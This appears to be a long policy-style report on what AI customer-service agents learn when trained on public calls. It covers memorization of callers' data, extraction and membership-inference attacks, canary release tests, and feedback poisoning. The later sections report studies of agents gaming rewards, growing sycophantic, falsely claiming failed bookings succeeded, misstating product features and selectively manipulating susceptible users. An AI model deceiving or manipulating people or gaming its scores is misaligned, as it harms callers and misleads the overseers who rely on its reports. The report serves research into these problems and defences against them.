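De-identification software misses some names and numbers, so a vendor should assume that a few callers' details will reach the model. Most of those details won't be recoverable from it. But a model that memorizes a phone number could give it to a stranger, and deleting the transcript won't remove the number from the weights.

### Why a model retains one caller's details

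A model can predict most words of an example reply from general patterns, such as the way agents confirm an order, but it can predict a stranger's phone number only by storing it. If every digit is equally likely, a ten-digit number contains about 33 bits of information (10 × log₂ 10).

A model can memorize parts of its training data even when it is far too small to store the whole set. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a model with about 600,000 weights on it. The model completed the number when given the start of the sentence and the first few digits. The researchers had stopped training at the usual point, before the model's predictions on new text began to get worse, so stopping there doesn't prevent memorization.

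Small training sets increase the risk of memorization because vendors often go through them several times. A number that appears in one call then affects the weights three or five times. Larger models also tend to memorize more. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) reports attempts to recover passages from the original training data of several related models. The attempts recovered 20% of the passages from a model with 125 million weights and 71% from one with 6 billion. The passages came from a benchmark whose designers had picked text that was fairly easy to extract, so the trend is more informative than the percentages.

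### Measuring memorization

Researchers mainly use three measures of memorization. One is verbatim extraction, which tests whether a model will output a secret word for word. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a secret extractable with *k* tokens of context if some *k*-token prompt makes the model continue with exactly that secret when the software always picks the most probable next token.

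Membership inference tests whether a particular conversation was in the training set, usually by checking whether the model gives it an unusually high probability. A successful test can harm someone even if the model never repeats any of their conversation. If the agent works for a debt collector, anyone whose call was in the training set probably had a debt.

Exposure detects memorization that is too weak for the model to output the secret. Carlini and colleagues introduced it for secrets that a tester has planted on purpose. The tester has the model assign a probability to every secret that could have been planted, sorts them, and finds the rank of the real one:

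$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of candidates})-\log_2(\text{rank of the true secret})$$

A random six-digit code has a million candidates, which gives these scores:

| Rank of the true code | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 500,000 | 1.0 bit |

A code that the model has not memorized is equally likely to have any rank. Its median exposure is 1 bit, and its average is higher, at about 1.44 bits, because a few codes rank high by luck. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) warns that scores between the extremes can be confusing, especially when a tester combines several. The probability that a code the model never saw scores *t* bits or more is about 2⁻ᵗ, so about one in a thousand such codes will reach 10 bits.

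A model may not output a secret even when the secret's exposure is high. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the planted number ranked first out of a billion possible numbers, yet the model's most probable first digit was wrong. A casual user would probably not have seen the number, but someone with access to the model's probabilities might have found it.

### What recent experiments recovered

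Al Sahili and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on emails from the energy company Enron. They mixed 2,000 emails containing phone numbers with 14,500 others and made three training passes through the set. Then they gave each model the text just before a phone number and counted how often it continued with the right digits.

| Model | Email included once | Twice | 3 times | 4 times | 5 times |
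|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

These rates are alarming, but the attacker needed the exact text that came before the number. Few people would have that text without the number, except perhaps someone with a redacted copy. The Enron emails are also public, so the models may already have been trained on some of the numbers.

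*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) avoids the second problem because it uses invented personal details. Furukawa and Oprea took medical and legal questions from Reddit, gave each person an invented identity, and used a language model to extend the exchanges into longer conversations. In a typical conversation, the assistant answers a health question and then writes to the user's doctor, including the user's date of birth and email address. Each invented person appeared in two or three conversations on average.

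The model tested was a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, after five passes over the fine-tuning data. The attacker was looking for one named person's details and needed to see the model's probabilities as well as its text. The table shows how often the right answer was among the attacker's top 50 guesses on the medical data, before and after fine-tuning.

| Detail | Attacker knows only the name | Attacker has the conversation with personal details removed |
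|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% → 15.7% | 8.0% → 22.6% |
| Email address | 7.9% → 15.9% | 9.0% → 20.8% |
| Date of birth | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 2.6% |

The "before" figures matter because an attacker can guess some cities and email addresses without any leak. With only a name and five guesses, the attacker found the email address 4.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% before fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea got similar results from a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they fine-tuned through Google's API. With only a name and 50 guesses, they found the email address 13.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning.

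Attackers may also be able to influence the training. A later study, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026), recovered about 2% of other contributors' questions almost word for word, and a malicious contributor could increase this rate by adding examples to the training set.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied details that appear only in the input, such as a name the caller gives but the agent never repeats. They used real records from a Munich hospital, including 26,306 discharge summaries, and trained a model with a billion weights to write follow-up plans. When an attacker supplied the 50 tokens before each name, the fine-tuned model completed one name correctly, and so did the original model. On a smaller set of pathology reports, neither completed any.

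When the attacker also had a name's first letter, the fine-tuned model gave 91 correct answers, up from 25. But these involved only 15 different names, the same number as before fine-tuning. For attacks without the first letter, Szep and colleagues also counted every name the model produced that appeared anywhere in the records. The total fell from 1,940 to 1,604 after fine-tuning, but the number of different names rose from 719 to 1,334. The model may have learned more of the hospital's names without learning which record each belonged to.

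### Copying a detail or memorizing it

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why these results differ so much. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a model with 20 billion weights to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They added 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit code that the model had to include in its reply. In one version of the training data, the customer's message also contained the code, while in the other they blanked it out of the message.

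When the message included the code, the model barely memorized it. After 64 appearances, median exposure was still below 1.2 bits, about what chance would produce. When the message left the code out, median exposure reached its maximum of 13.3 bits after only 16 appearances. The researchers also replaced the codes in the messages with new ones, and the model trained with visible codes gave the new code every time. It had learned to copy the code from the message, while the model trained without visible codes could get the code right only by memorizing it.

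This fits Furukawa and Oprea's results. In the example they print, the patient asks the assistant to include her date of birth and email address but doesn't give them, so the model has to supply details it can't see.

It may be fairly safe to train on a reply in which an agent reads back an address the caller has just given. It is riskier if the agent looked up the address in a restaurant's records and the training example leaves out the record.

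Imperfect cleaning can also create the riskier situation. If the software removes a phone number from the caller's message but misses it in the agent's reply, the model has to learn a number it could otherwise have copied. The vendor should replace each detail with the same invented one throughout the conversation, and include in the training data any record the agent looked up, cleaned in the same way.

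### How closely the experiments resemble real agents

Most of the test models are small compared with a leading chatbot, but this matters less for phone agents, because some vendors choose small models for their speed. Size can still make a big difference. When Furukawa and Oprea gave the attacker five guesses and a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning slightly reduced the attacker's success at finding email addresses with a model of 3 billion weights, but increased it by 4.8 percentage points at 7 billion and 13.8 points at 14 billion. Szep and colleagues found no consistent increase of this kind in models of 8 to 12 billion weights.

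The training sets differ more. A large vendor may have millions of conversations and train on them once, while most of the experiments used thousands and trained on them several times. According to Al Sahili and colleagues, earlier research found that even strong membership inference attacks have limited success against models trained on each example only once. A vendor that fine-tunes a separate model for one clinic trains under conditions much closer to those in the experiments.

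The attacker's access also differs. Someone phoning a restaurant can't see the model's probabilities and can't easily make it continue a chosen piece of text. The vendor's engineers can do both, and outside developers may be able to if the vendor sells them access to the model, as Intercom does with Apex.

### Fewer repetitions

The simplest defense is to limit how often the same person's details appear in training, by capping the number of calls from each caller and the number of passes over the data. The evidence for this looks mixed. Al Sahili and colleagues found that extra copies greatly increased extraction, but Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent effect for details that appeared fewer than ten times. In Szep and colleagues' hospital data, how often a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it.

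The studies addressed different questions. Al Sahili and colleagues copied whole emails, so the text around each number stayed the same. In the other two, details that appeared more often also appeared in different contexts, and that variation can matter more than the count. Some of the most frequent names in the hospital records were in page headers, which were irrelevant to the task, and the model memorized those names only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times larger. A cap is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, but it doesn't ensure that a detail won't be memorized.

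Removing near-duplicate calls may also protect other callers. Schwarzschild and colleagues planted some codes four times each in training data. The median exposure of these codes, a measure of memorization, was 3.4 bits when every planted code appeared four times, but it reached the maximum when other codes appeared more often. Similarly, 50 nearly identical calls from one regular customer could make the model more likely to memorize a stranger's details.

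### Training on replies only

Supervised fine-tuning normally trains the model to predict only the agent's replies, so this defense usually requires no change to training. The hospital results suggest that it works fairly well for names that never appear in a reply.

An auditor should check that the vendor trains the model to predict only the agent's replies, because some training software trains it to predict the whole transcript by default. Training only on the replies doesn't protect details that appear in them, so the vendor still has to look for names and numbers there.

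### Output filters and trained refusals

A filter checks the agent's reply before the caller hears it. A filter that blocks every phone number would stop an ordering agent from reading numbers back, which it often has to do. A better filter would compare each number or address with the current call, the customer's record and the restaurant's own details, and block anything that appears in none of them. Names are harder to filter this way because many people share them.

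Furukawa and Oprea point out that filtering restricts the model's output without removing what the model has memorized. It gives no protection if the vendor later releases the weights or lets developers use the model without the filter.

Preference training can also make a model less likely to reveal personal details. Szep and colleagues trained the model to prefer versions of passages with the names masked. In a model with 8 billion weights, this reduced the number of times names from the hospital records appeared in its output from 5,469 to 18, while its score for writing follow-up plans fell from 73.9 to 70.1. But the method needs examples in which someone has already found the names, and it gives no guarantee about details that the testers didn't try to extract.

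### Differential privacy

Differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the trained model, although vendors often apply the limit to single records instead. During training, the software calculates how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a set size, and adds random noise to the total.

Suppose *D* and *D′* are two training sets that differ in one record, and *M* is the training procedure, including its random noise. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models:

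$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, adding one call can make any given outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 6, the factor is about 400, which is a weak formal guarantee. Actual leakage often falls by more than the guarantee requires. At Szep and colleagues' hospital, the model produced names from the records an average of 1,562 times over several training runs without differential privacy, and 327 times with it. But differential privacy worked less well on larger models. A model with 8 billion weights completed 13 names correctly with it and 8 without it.

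The cost in quality varies widely. The table shows Szep and colleagues' scores for the model with a billion weights.

| Task | Without differential privacy | With ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting financial texts by type | 87.2 | 74.8 |
| Extracting facts from pathology reports | 86.2 | 55.1 |
| Writing follow-up plans | 71.5 | 69.9 |

The pathology set was the smallest, with 2,553 reports, so each report's contribution was harder to distinguish from the noise. A vendor with millions of calls might lose less. Szep and colleagues also found that the results of this kind of training varied substantially between runs.

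### Counting protection per person

If each call counts as a separate record, the guarantee is much weaker for people who phone often. Suppose a customer has 20 calls in the training set. To compare that set with one that contains none of her calls, remove them one at a time. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so the combined limit is:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{20\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_{\text{without her}})\in S]+\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{19\varepsilon}\right)$$

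Her bound is therefore 20ε, and δ grows as well. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 per call, the factor is about 485 million and the last term is about 2,800. Since no probability can exceed 1, she no longer has any guarantee under the formula. A vendor that advertises "ε = 1" without saying what it counts as a record could be offering no guarantee to the customers who call most often.

The vendor can fix this by treating all of a caller's conversations as one record and limiting their combined effect on the weights. It has to group the calls by phone number before deleting the numbers, which is imperfect because families share phones and some people have two. Grouping also doesn't protect a neighbor whose address several callers mention. Szep and colleagues couldn't test protection per patient because their data didn't show which records belonged to the same person.

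### Whether reinforcement learning memorizes less

All the fine-tuning experiments above began with supervised fine-tuning, and Schwarzschild and colleagues limit their conclusions to it. There is good theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to memorize fewer secrets that are not in the input. The model writes its own practice replies, so it would produce an unseen six-digit code only about once in a million attempts. A yes-or-no reward also carries at most one bit of information about each attempt, while the code contains 19.9 bits.

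This argument doesn't cover a code already in the customer's request. The model can get a high reward for copying it, perhaps many times. The copying results suggest that the model memorizes little this way, but someone would have to test that under reinforcement learning. An automatic scorer trained on old conversations could also memorize them. A vendor that starts with supervised fine-tuning can't assume that later reinforcement learning will erase what the model memorized.

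### A release test

Before releasing a model, a vendor can test for memorization by planting invented secrets, which researchers call canaries, in the training data and trying to extract them from the trained model. The following test combines methods from several studies, and an outside auditor could repeat it.

1. **Create the secrets.** The auditor invents callers, gives each a random six-digit code, and keeps the list from the training team so that nobody can filter the codes out. Some of the codes stay out of the training data for comparison.

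2. **Plant them in different places.** In one group of conversations, the caller states the code and the agent repeats it. In another, only the agent's reply contains it. In a third, only the caller's message does. Each group needs at least 300 codes, repeated as often as the vendor's cap allows.

3. **Test the cleaning too.** The auditor plants one set of conversations before de-identification and another after it. The first shows whether the whole process works, and the second shows what happens when the cleaning misses something. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of models for cybersecurity teams, similarly runs planted identifiers through its cleaning tool and keeps the originals to test the model.

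4. **Train as usual.** The vendor spreads the planted conversations through the training data and uses the same settings and stages as for the real release.

5. **Try to recover the codes.** The auditor removes each code from the input and checks whether the model still produces it, then tries a substitute code to see whether the model is copying. Testers should do this with access to the model's probabilities, and again through the ordinary phone line or chat window.

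6. **Apply a rule fixed in advance.** For example, the model passes if it never outputs a missing code and fewer than three codes in each group of 300 score above 10 bits. Chance alone would produce three or more in only about one group in 300.

7. **Repeat the test** for each language the agent speaks and each time the vendor retrains the model.

Planting more codes lets the auditor rule out lower rates of memorization. If the model reveals none of 300 codes, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would reveal fewer than 1% of similar secrets. The cybersecurity study planted 20 identifiers, with ten copies of each. That is enough to compare training methods, but recovering none of the 20 would rule out only rates above about 14%.

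The timing in step 4 can greatly change the result. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' banking test, codes planted early in training had a median exposure of 3.7 bits, while those planted late reached the maximum of 13.3. When the researchers made smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of training, as many developers do, the late codes scored only 1.3 bits. A vendor could therefore pass by planting every code at a point in training that produces low exposure.

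The auditor also needs to know that the test can detect memorization at all. A separate training run should include codes that are repeated dozens of times and appear only in the replies. The test ought to find these codes. They shouldn't go into the main run because they can raise the other codes' scores.

Languages need separate tests because the evidence doesn't show which are safest. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) compared four languages in *The Model's Language Matters* and found the most extraction in Italian. But Szep and colleagues found less in Italian than in English or Spanish. Mishra and colleagues used a different base model for each language, so their result may partly reflect differences between the models.

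### The case that leaks are rare

The best evidence that leaks are rare comes from a test of Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and that learned from the emails of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues planted random phrases in its training data, which contained about a billion word sequences, and repeated each phrase between 1 and 10,000 times. The model showed no sign of memorizing the rarest phrases. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits, far too low for their extraction methods to recover it.

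Recent studies give some support to the view that the risk from memorization is low. Mishra and colleagues found that most texts had almost no measurable effect on their fine-tuned models, and their membership inference was right only 50% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Attackers who succeeded more often usually had much of the original text or could see the model's probabilities. A criminal also has easier ways to find a stranger's address than querying an agent thousands of times. Iruda's leaks don't show that models often memorize private messages, because its first version chose its replies from stored sentences.

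The lack of known leaks from phone agents is weaker evidence. If an agent reads out a stranger's phone number, the caller will probably assume that it made a mistake, and the stranger will never hear about it.

Smart Compose also used a model that was small by today's standards and a training set so large that each secret was a tiny part of it, conditions that many vendors lack. A vendor that pools calls from thousands of restaurants and trains on each call once can reasonably claim similar protection. Training a separate model for each restaurant may help a vendor under California's extension test, but it makes memorization more likely because each model learns from far fewer calls, probably over several passes.

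## Controlling what the model learns to value

Training an agent on conversations with the public changes its conduct as well as its skill. Even a model that has memorized no personal details can learn to rush callers. An agent can learn such conduct in three ways, which correspond roughly to supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. It can copy the tone and tactics in the transcripts, learn to give the kind of reply that earlier callers reacted well to, or learn to bring about whatever the business counts as success, such as a closed case. Here, a model's "values" are how it tends to behave when a good score and the caller's interest conflict.

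### Copying the transcripts

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model how the staff in its examples behave, as well as what answers they give. If the staff repeat each order back, the model will do the same. A model trained on conversations from a cancellation line will learn to stall customers if the line's top-rated employees don't admit that customers can cancel until asked a third time.

It is worth training a model to copy good tactics. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao and Shen extracted service strategies from experts' conversations, then added reinforcement learning scored against a written rubric. In live tests, their model raised issue resolution by 23.67% and cut transfers to human staff by 6.6%. Because the model was trained with both methods, these gains can't be attributed to copying alone. Fewer transfers are an improvement only if the people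 who stayed with the software didn't need a human.

Models can copy bad habits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested for sycophancy in three models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The tests measured whether each copy gave up correct answers under pressure, sided with the user's stated opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice. After imitation training alone, the models already scored at least 92% as high as after preference training, which researchers have mostly blamed for sycophancy because people like agreement. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

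Researchers haven't settled where sycophancy starts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one team found it in models trained only on raw text, but that the result did not hold for OpenAI's models of that kind. Either way, a vendor should check its transcripts for flattery as well as for names. There is probably plenty of it, because soothing angry people is part of a customer service job.

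Yang and colleagues' result doesn't rule out customers' reactions as a cause of models siding with users, because their three models were trained with published research recipes and didn't learn from a live product's ratings or resolution rate. Later training also mattered a lot in one case. On the opinion test, the model OLMo 3 sided with users 79.6% of the time after imitation training and 93.5% in its final version.

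### Learning from people's reactions

A model can learn useful things from users' reactions. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite the replies that users complained about. They also used requests that drew no complaint for training. For these, the model writes 64 replies, and an automatic scorer ranks them, partly by what the user's past conversations suggest they like. The resulting model won 77.9% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an automatic judge compares two models' replies. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out where a math solution went wrong without correcting it. Training on rewrites of those solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

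Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewriting and the scorer. They take a conversation *x*, the model's reply *y* and the user's next message *o*. Then they ask how probable each token of the reply would have been if the model had known what the user was about to write:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

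Here *y*ᵢ is the token and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the reply before it. Suppose a user asks for only a yes or no, gets a full sentence and repeats the instruction. Conditioning the model on the repeated instruction makes the extra words less probable, so *A*ᵢ is negative for them and training makes them rarer.

Training on 14,000 real conversations raised the AlpacaEval score of a model with 8 billion weights from 49.3% to 51.9% and slightly improved its results on every other test. A model with 4 billion weights rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard math and coding questions. Most of the gains are modest, but this training needs no annotators, only logs that a vendor already has.

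Both groups mainly measured whether models follow instructions and answer correctly. A vendor can't tell from their results whether its agent will stay honest with a caller who has no way to check the answer.

Users' reactions are also a noisy guide to quality. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Reading through them, they saw users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage further harmful answers. Training on replies rewritten in response to complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Feedback was also difficult to detect, and GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages containing it in hand-labeled conversations.

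For its live chatbot, Meta tried a simpler signal, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer to predict these hearts and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. When the heart score had a small weight, users left hearts 9.7% more often. Tripling the weight raised the increase to 28%, but helpfulness fell more than it had with the small weight. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions.

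When training gave hearts too much weight, the model began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often left a heart when saying goodbye. The scorer also gave appropriate refusals lower scores, and removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, mostly in conversations about personal writing, recommendations or bonding with the AI. A model trained on hearts therefore learns mainly from people having rather affectionate conversations.

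### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Its responses validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the clicks were probably only part of the cause of the sycophancy.

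OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the test and trial results. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included the same thumbs-up clicks that the training had rewarded. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Users click within seconds of reading a reply, so their clicks don't reflect the consequences of bad advice, which can take weeks to appear.

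Any vendor that trains on end-of-call ratings could make the same mistake. OpenAI had a huge audience and noticed within days. But someone who phones a restaurant hears only one call and has nothing to compare it with, so an ordering agent could drift for much longer before anyone complained.

### Rewarding resolved cases

A business outcome looks like a better reward than a click because it records what happened rather than how the customer felt. Intercom's results support this. According to VentureBeat, the company reports a 73.1% resolution rate for its first Apex model, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Fin reports that the next version had 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented statements). Training on real outcomes may well have contributed, but Intercom also changed the underlying model between the two versions.

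The weakness is that a conversation can count as resolved when the customer leaves in frustration. For billing, Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more. It calls the second kind an "assumed resolution" and charges the business $0.99 for either. A frustrated customer's departure counts unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation.

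This correction misses some failures. The opening post of the August 2026 forum thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* pointed out that it doesn't catch customers who give up on the chat and email three days later. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, bosbeest (2025), a business customer, complained that Fin's wrong answers counted as resolutions when staff corrected them before the end customer could ask for a human.

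None of this shows that Intercom trains on its billing count. VentureBeat reports that the training taught Apex to distinguish a solved problem from a customer who is still frustrated, and Fin's figure for the second version covers only confirmed resolutions. But a less careful vendor, or one with fewer engineers, could easily train on the billing count it already has.

In an invented example, an agent can handle refund calls in two ways. It can honestly explain how to claim, or it can discourage the caller by dwelling on the paperwork and the long wait.

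| | Honest reply | Discouraging reply |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies before training | 95% | 5% |
| Calls scored as resolved | 60% | 75% |
| Calls in which the caller's problem was really solved | 57% | 15% |

The discouraging reply scores better because callers give up. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If the training works perfectly, it gives each reply a weight based on its starting share and its average reward *r*:

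$$\text{weight}(y)=\text{starting share}(y)\times e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.05, the weight of the discouraging reply relative to the honest one is:

$$\frac{0.05\times e^{0.75/0.05}}{0.95\times e^{0.60/0.05}}=\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times e^{3}\approx 1.06$$

Its share of all replies is therefore 1.06/2.06, or about 51%. The vendor's measured resolution rate rises from 61% to 68%, while the share of callers whose problem was really solved falls from 55% to 35%. This can happen without anyone at the vendor intending it or even knowing that the agent gives a discouraging reply.

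The result depends heavily on β. With β = 0.5, the discouraging reply would reach 6.6%, but with β = 0.02 it would reach 99%. A real model might also never produce the discouraging reply, in which case training couldn't reward it.

### Learning whom to mislead

Models have learned to give such replies in simulations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a safety-tuned model with 8 billion weights on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, customers asked the model to book tickets, but the booking tool failed, which the customers couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to bring bad feedback, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk customers out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. Talking customers out of a trip is much like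 discouraging a refund.

In another setting, which resembled therapy, most simulated users gave sensible feedback, but some rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their plans and behaved properly with almost everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

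Two obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests more than its behavior. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

The experiment made manipulation easier to learn than it would be from real phone calls. Language models played all the users, and the descriptions of susceptible people strongly hinted at their gullibility. A restaurant's agent has much less information about its callers, though a hesitant voice or an apologetic manner might suggest that a caller is susceptible.

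Later research supports the basic concern. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on simulated customers' ratings at the end of each conversation. The ratings kept rising while the customers' real benefit fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did.

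Examples from live products have so far been milder. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding agent that the software company Cursor retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. The share of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, but the agent learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor was discarding examples in which the agent gave its tools an invalid command, so the agent learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

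Customer service has a similar gap. If the last message from Intercom's agent, Fin, was a clarifying question and the customer never answers, the company's billing rules classify the conversation as abandoned, neither a success nor an escalation. A vendor that dropped abandoned conversations from its training data would give its agent an incentive to ask another question whenever a case looked hard.

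These companies have reported minor gaming of the score but no targeted manipulation. That is mildly reassuring, but companies mostly watch averages across all users, which are a poor way to find an agent that mistreats 2% of users.

### Training on conversations the model shaped

An agent's behavior affects the conversations it is later trained on. In the refund example, a second round of training that started from the new model would increase how often the agent gives the discouraging reply from 51% to about 96%. People who gave up might also stop calling, so later transcripts would include fewer of the callers the agent had failed.

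Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied such loops over long periods. He gave very small models a job, simulated the users' reactions and retrained the models every night on the attempts that seemed successful. On an online shopping task, models that learned only from true successes improved from 13 to 62 points out of 100 within a week. Models that judged their own work improved at first, but over a year their average fell to 5, below where they had started.

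When the models learned from users instead, much of the damage came from misread politeness. Some simulated shoppers thanked the agent warmly for trying and left without buying anything. Software classified these thanks as approval and added the failed conversations to the training data, and three of five models collapsed after the first night, meaning that they stopped completing purchases.

In a customer service test, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking correctly. They sincerely thanked it even when it had failed, and 80% of the conversations used for training were failures. After training, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Callers are often in the same position, since a person who hears "I've canceled that for you" learns whether that's true only when the next bill arrives.

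Even training on true successes made the larger model worse at some tasks. About three quarters of the successes came from airline bookings, where the models already did best. The larger model improved there from 28% to 35%, but fell from 11% to 6% on retail and from 32% to 10% on phone plans, which were not in its training examples. The tests were small, so the retail change could be chance. Kongsilp's models, with at most 1.7 billion weights, are far smaller than Apex, and larger models may lose less ability on other tasks.

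Still, the result is relevant to the stated aim of having Fin learn "from every successful resolution". Successes are most common in easy cases. Intercom also doesn't train on conversations with human staff, so Fin doesn't learn how they solved the cases it passed to them. A vendor in that position should reserve a fixed share of the training data for rare and difficult requests, so that they don't become scarcer with each round.

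### Whose values enter

The deployer chooses the agent's goal, and callers have no say in it. A shop can ask its agent to answer questions, sell more or keep refunds down. Prices also show what the companies care about. Intercom charges $0.99 when its agent, Fin, resolves a problem, but $9.99 when Fin passes a promising lead to the sales team. At those prices, a vendor that used its revenue as the reward would train its agent to value one lead as much as about ten solved problems.

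Bystanders usually don't know that a reaction such as a sigh or a "fine, whatever" might count as a judgment. When the vendor combines these reactions into one default manner, the result tends to suit the majority. Jin and colleagues estimated from the conversations of 5,000 ChatGPT users that about 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers a beginner could follow. Training on the average would suit the first group at the expense of the second. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

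The channels and languages a model handles also determine whose reactions it learns from. When Intercom launched Apex, the model handled only English-language chats and emails, according to Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*, so its early conversations didn't include people who phoned or who wrote in Portuguese. Intercom also leaves businesses with EU workspaces out of the training data, so their customers may get a model tuned to the reactions of people elsewhere.

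Opt-in rules also affect whose calls the model learns from. Suppose that 20% of a clinic's callers speak English as a second language, and that 5% of them agree to training, compared with 12% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 calls, the training set would contain 1,000 from the first group and 9,600 from the second, so the first group's share would fall from 20% to about 9%. The vendor could restore the 20% share by counting each of that group's calls a little more than twice, but this can't supply the accents and problems of the people who refused, and it increases the risk that the model memorizes the calls given extra weight.

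### Deliberate poisoning

Some people may give dishonest feedback. Williams and colleagues list this as one reason user feedback goes wrong, and the users Liu, Zhang and Choi saw praising harmful answers were doing something close to it. A rival business might reward an agent's mistakes, and a group of customers might praise the agent whenever it gives an unauthorized discount.

Rare signals are the easiest to distort. At the rate Meta observed, a million messages yield roughly 1,000 heart reactions, so adding 100 dishonest ones would make them 9% of the total. A vendor can limit how much any one account or phone number contributes, look for sudden bursts of similar reactions, and delay using new data so that someone can check it first. These measures work less well on a public phone line, where callers have no accounts and can hide their numbers. The strongest protection is to reward facts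 the caller can't fake, such as whether the restaurant accepted the order as correct.

### Would leaving bystanders out make models less representative?

Vendors can argue that they need the public's conversations for training, and the argument is strong for phone agents. The account holders are restaurant owners and clinic managers, who rarely call their own agents as customers or patients. Without calls from the public, the vendor would have to rely on invented calls and paid annotators, and Han and colleagues warn that annotators following written guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. Staff may also find it hard to imagine how someone with a speech impairment would place an order.

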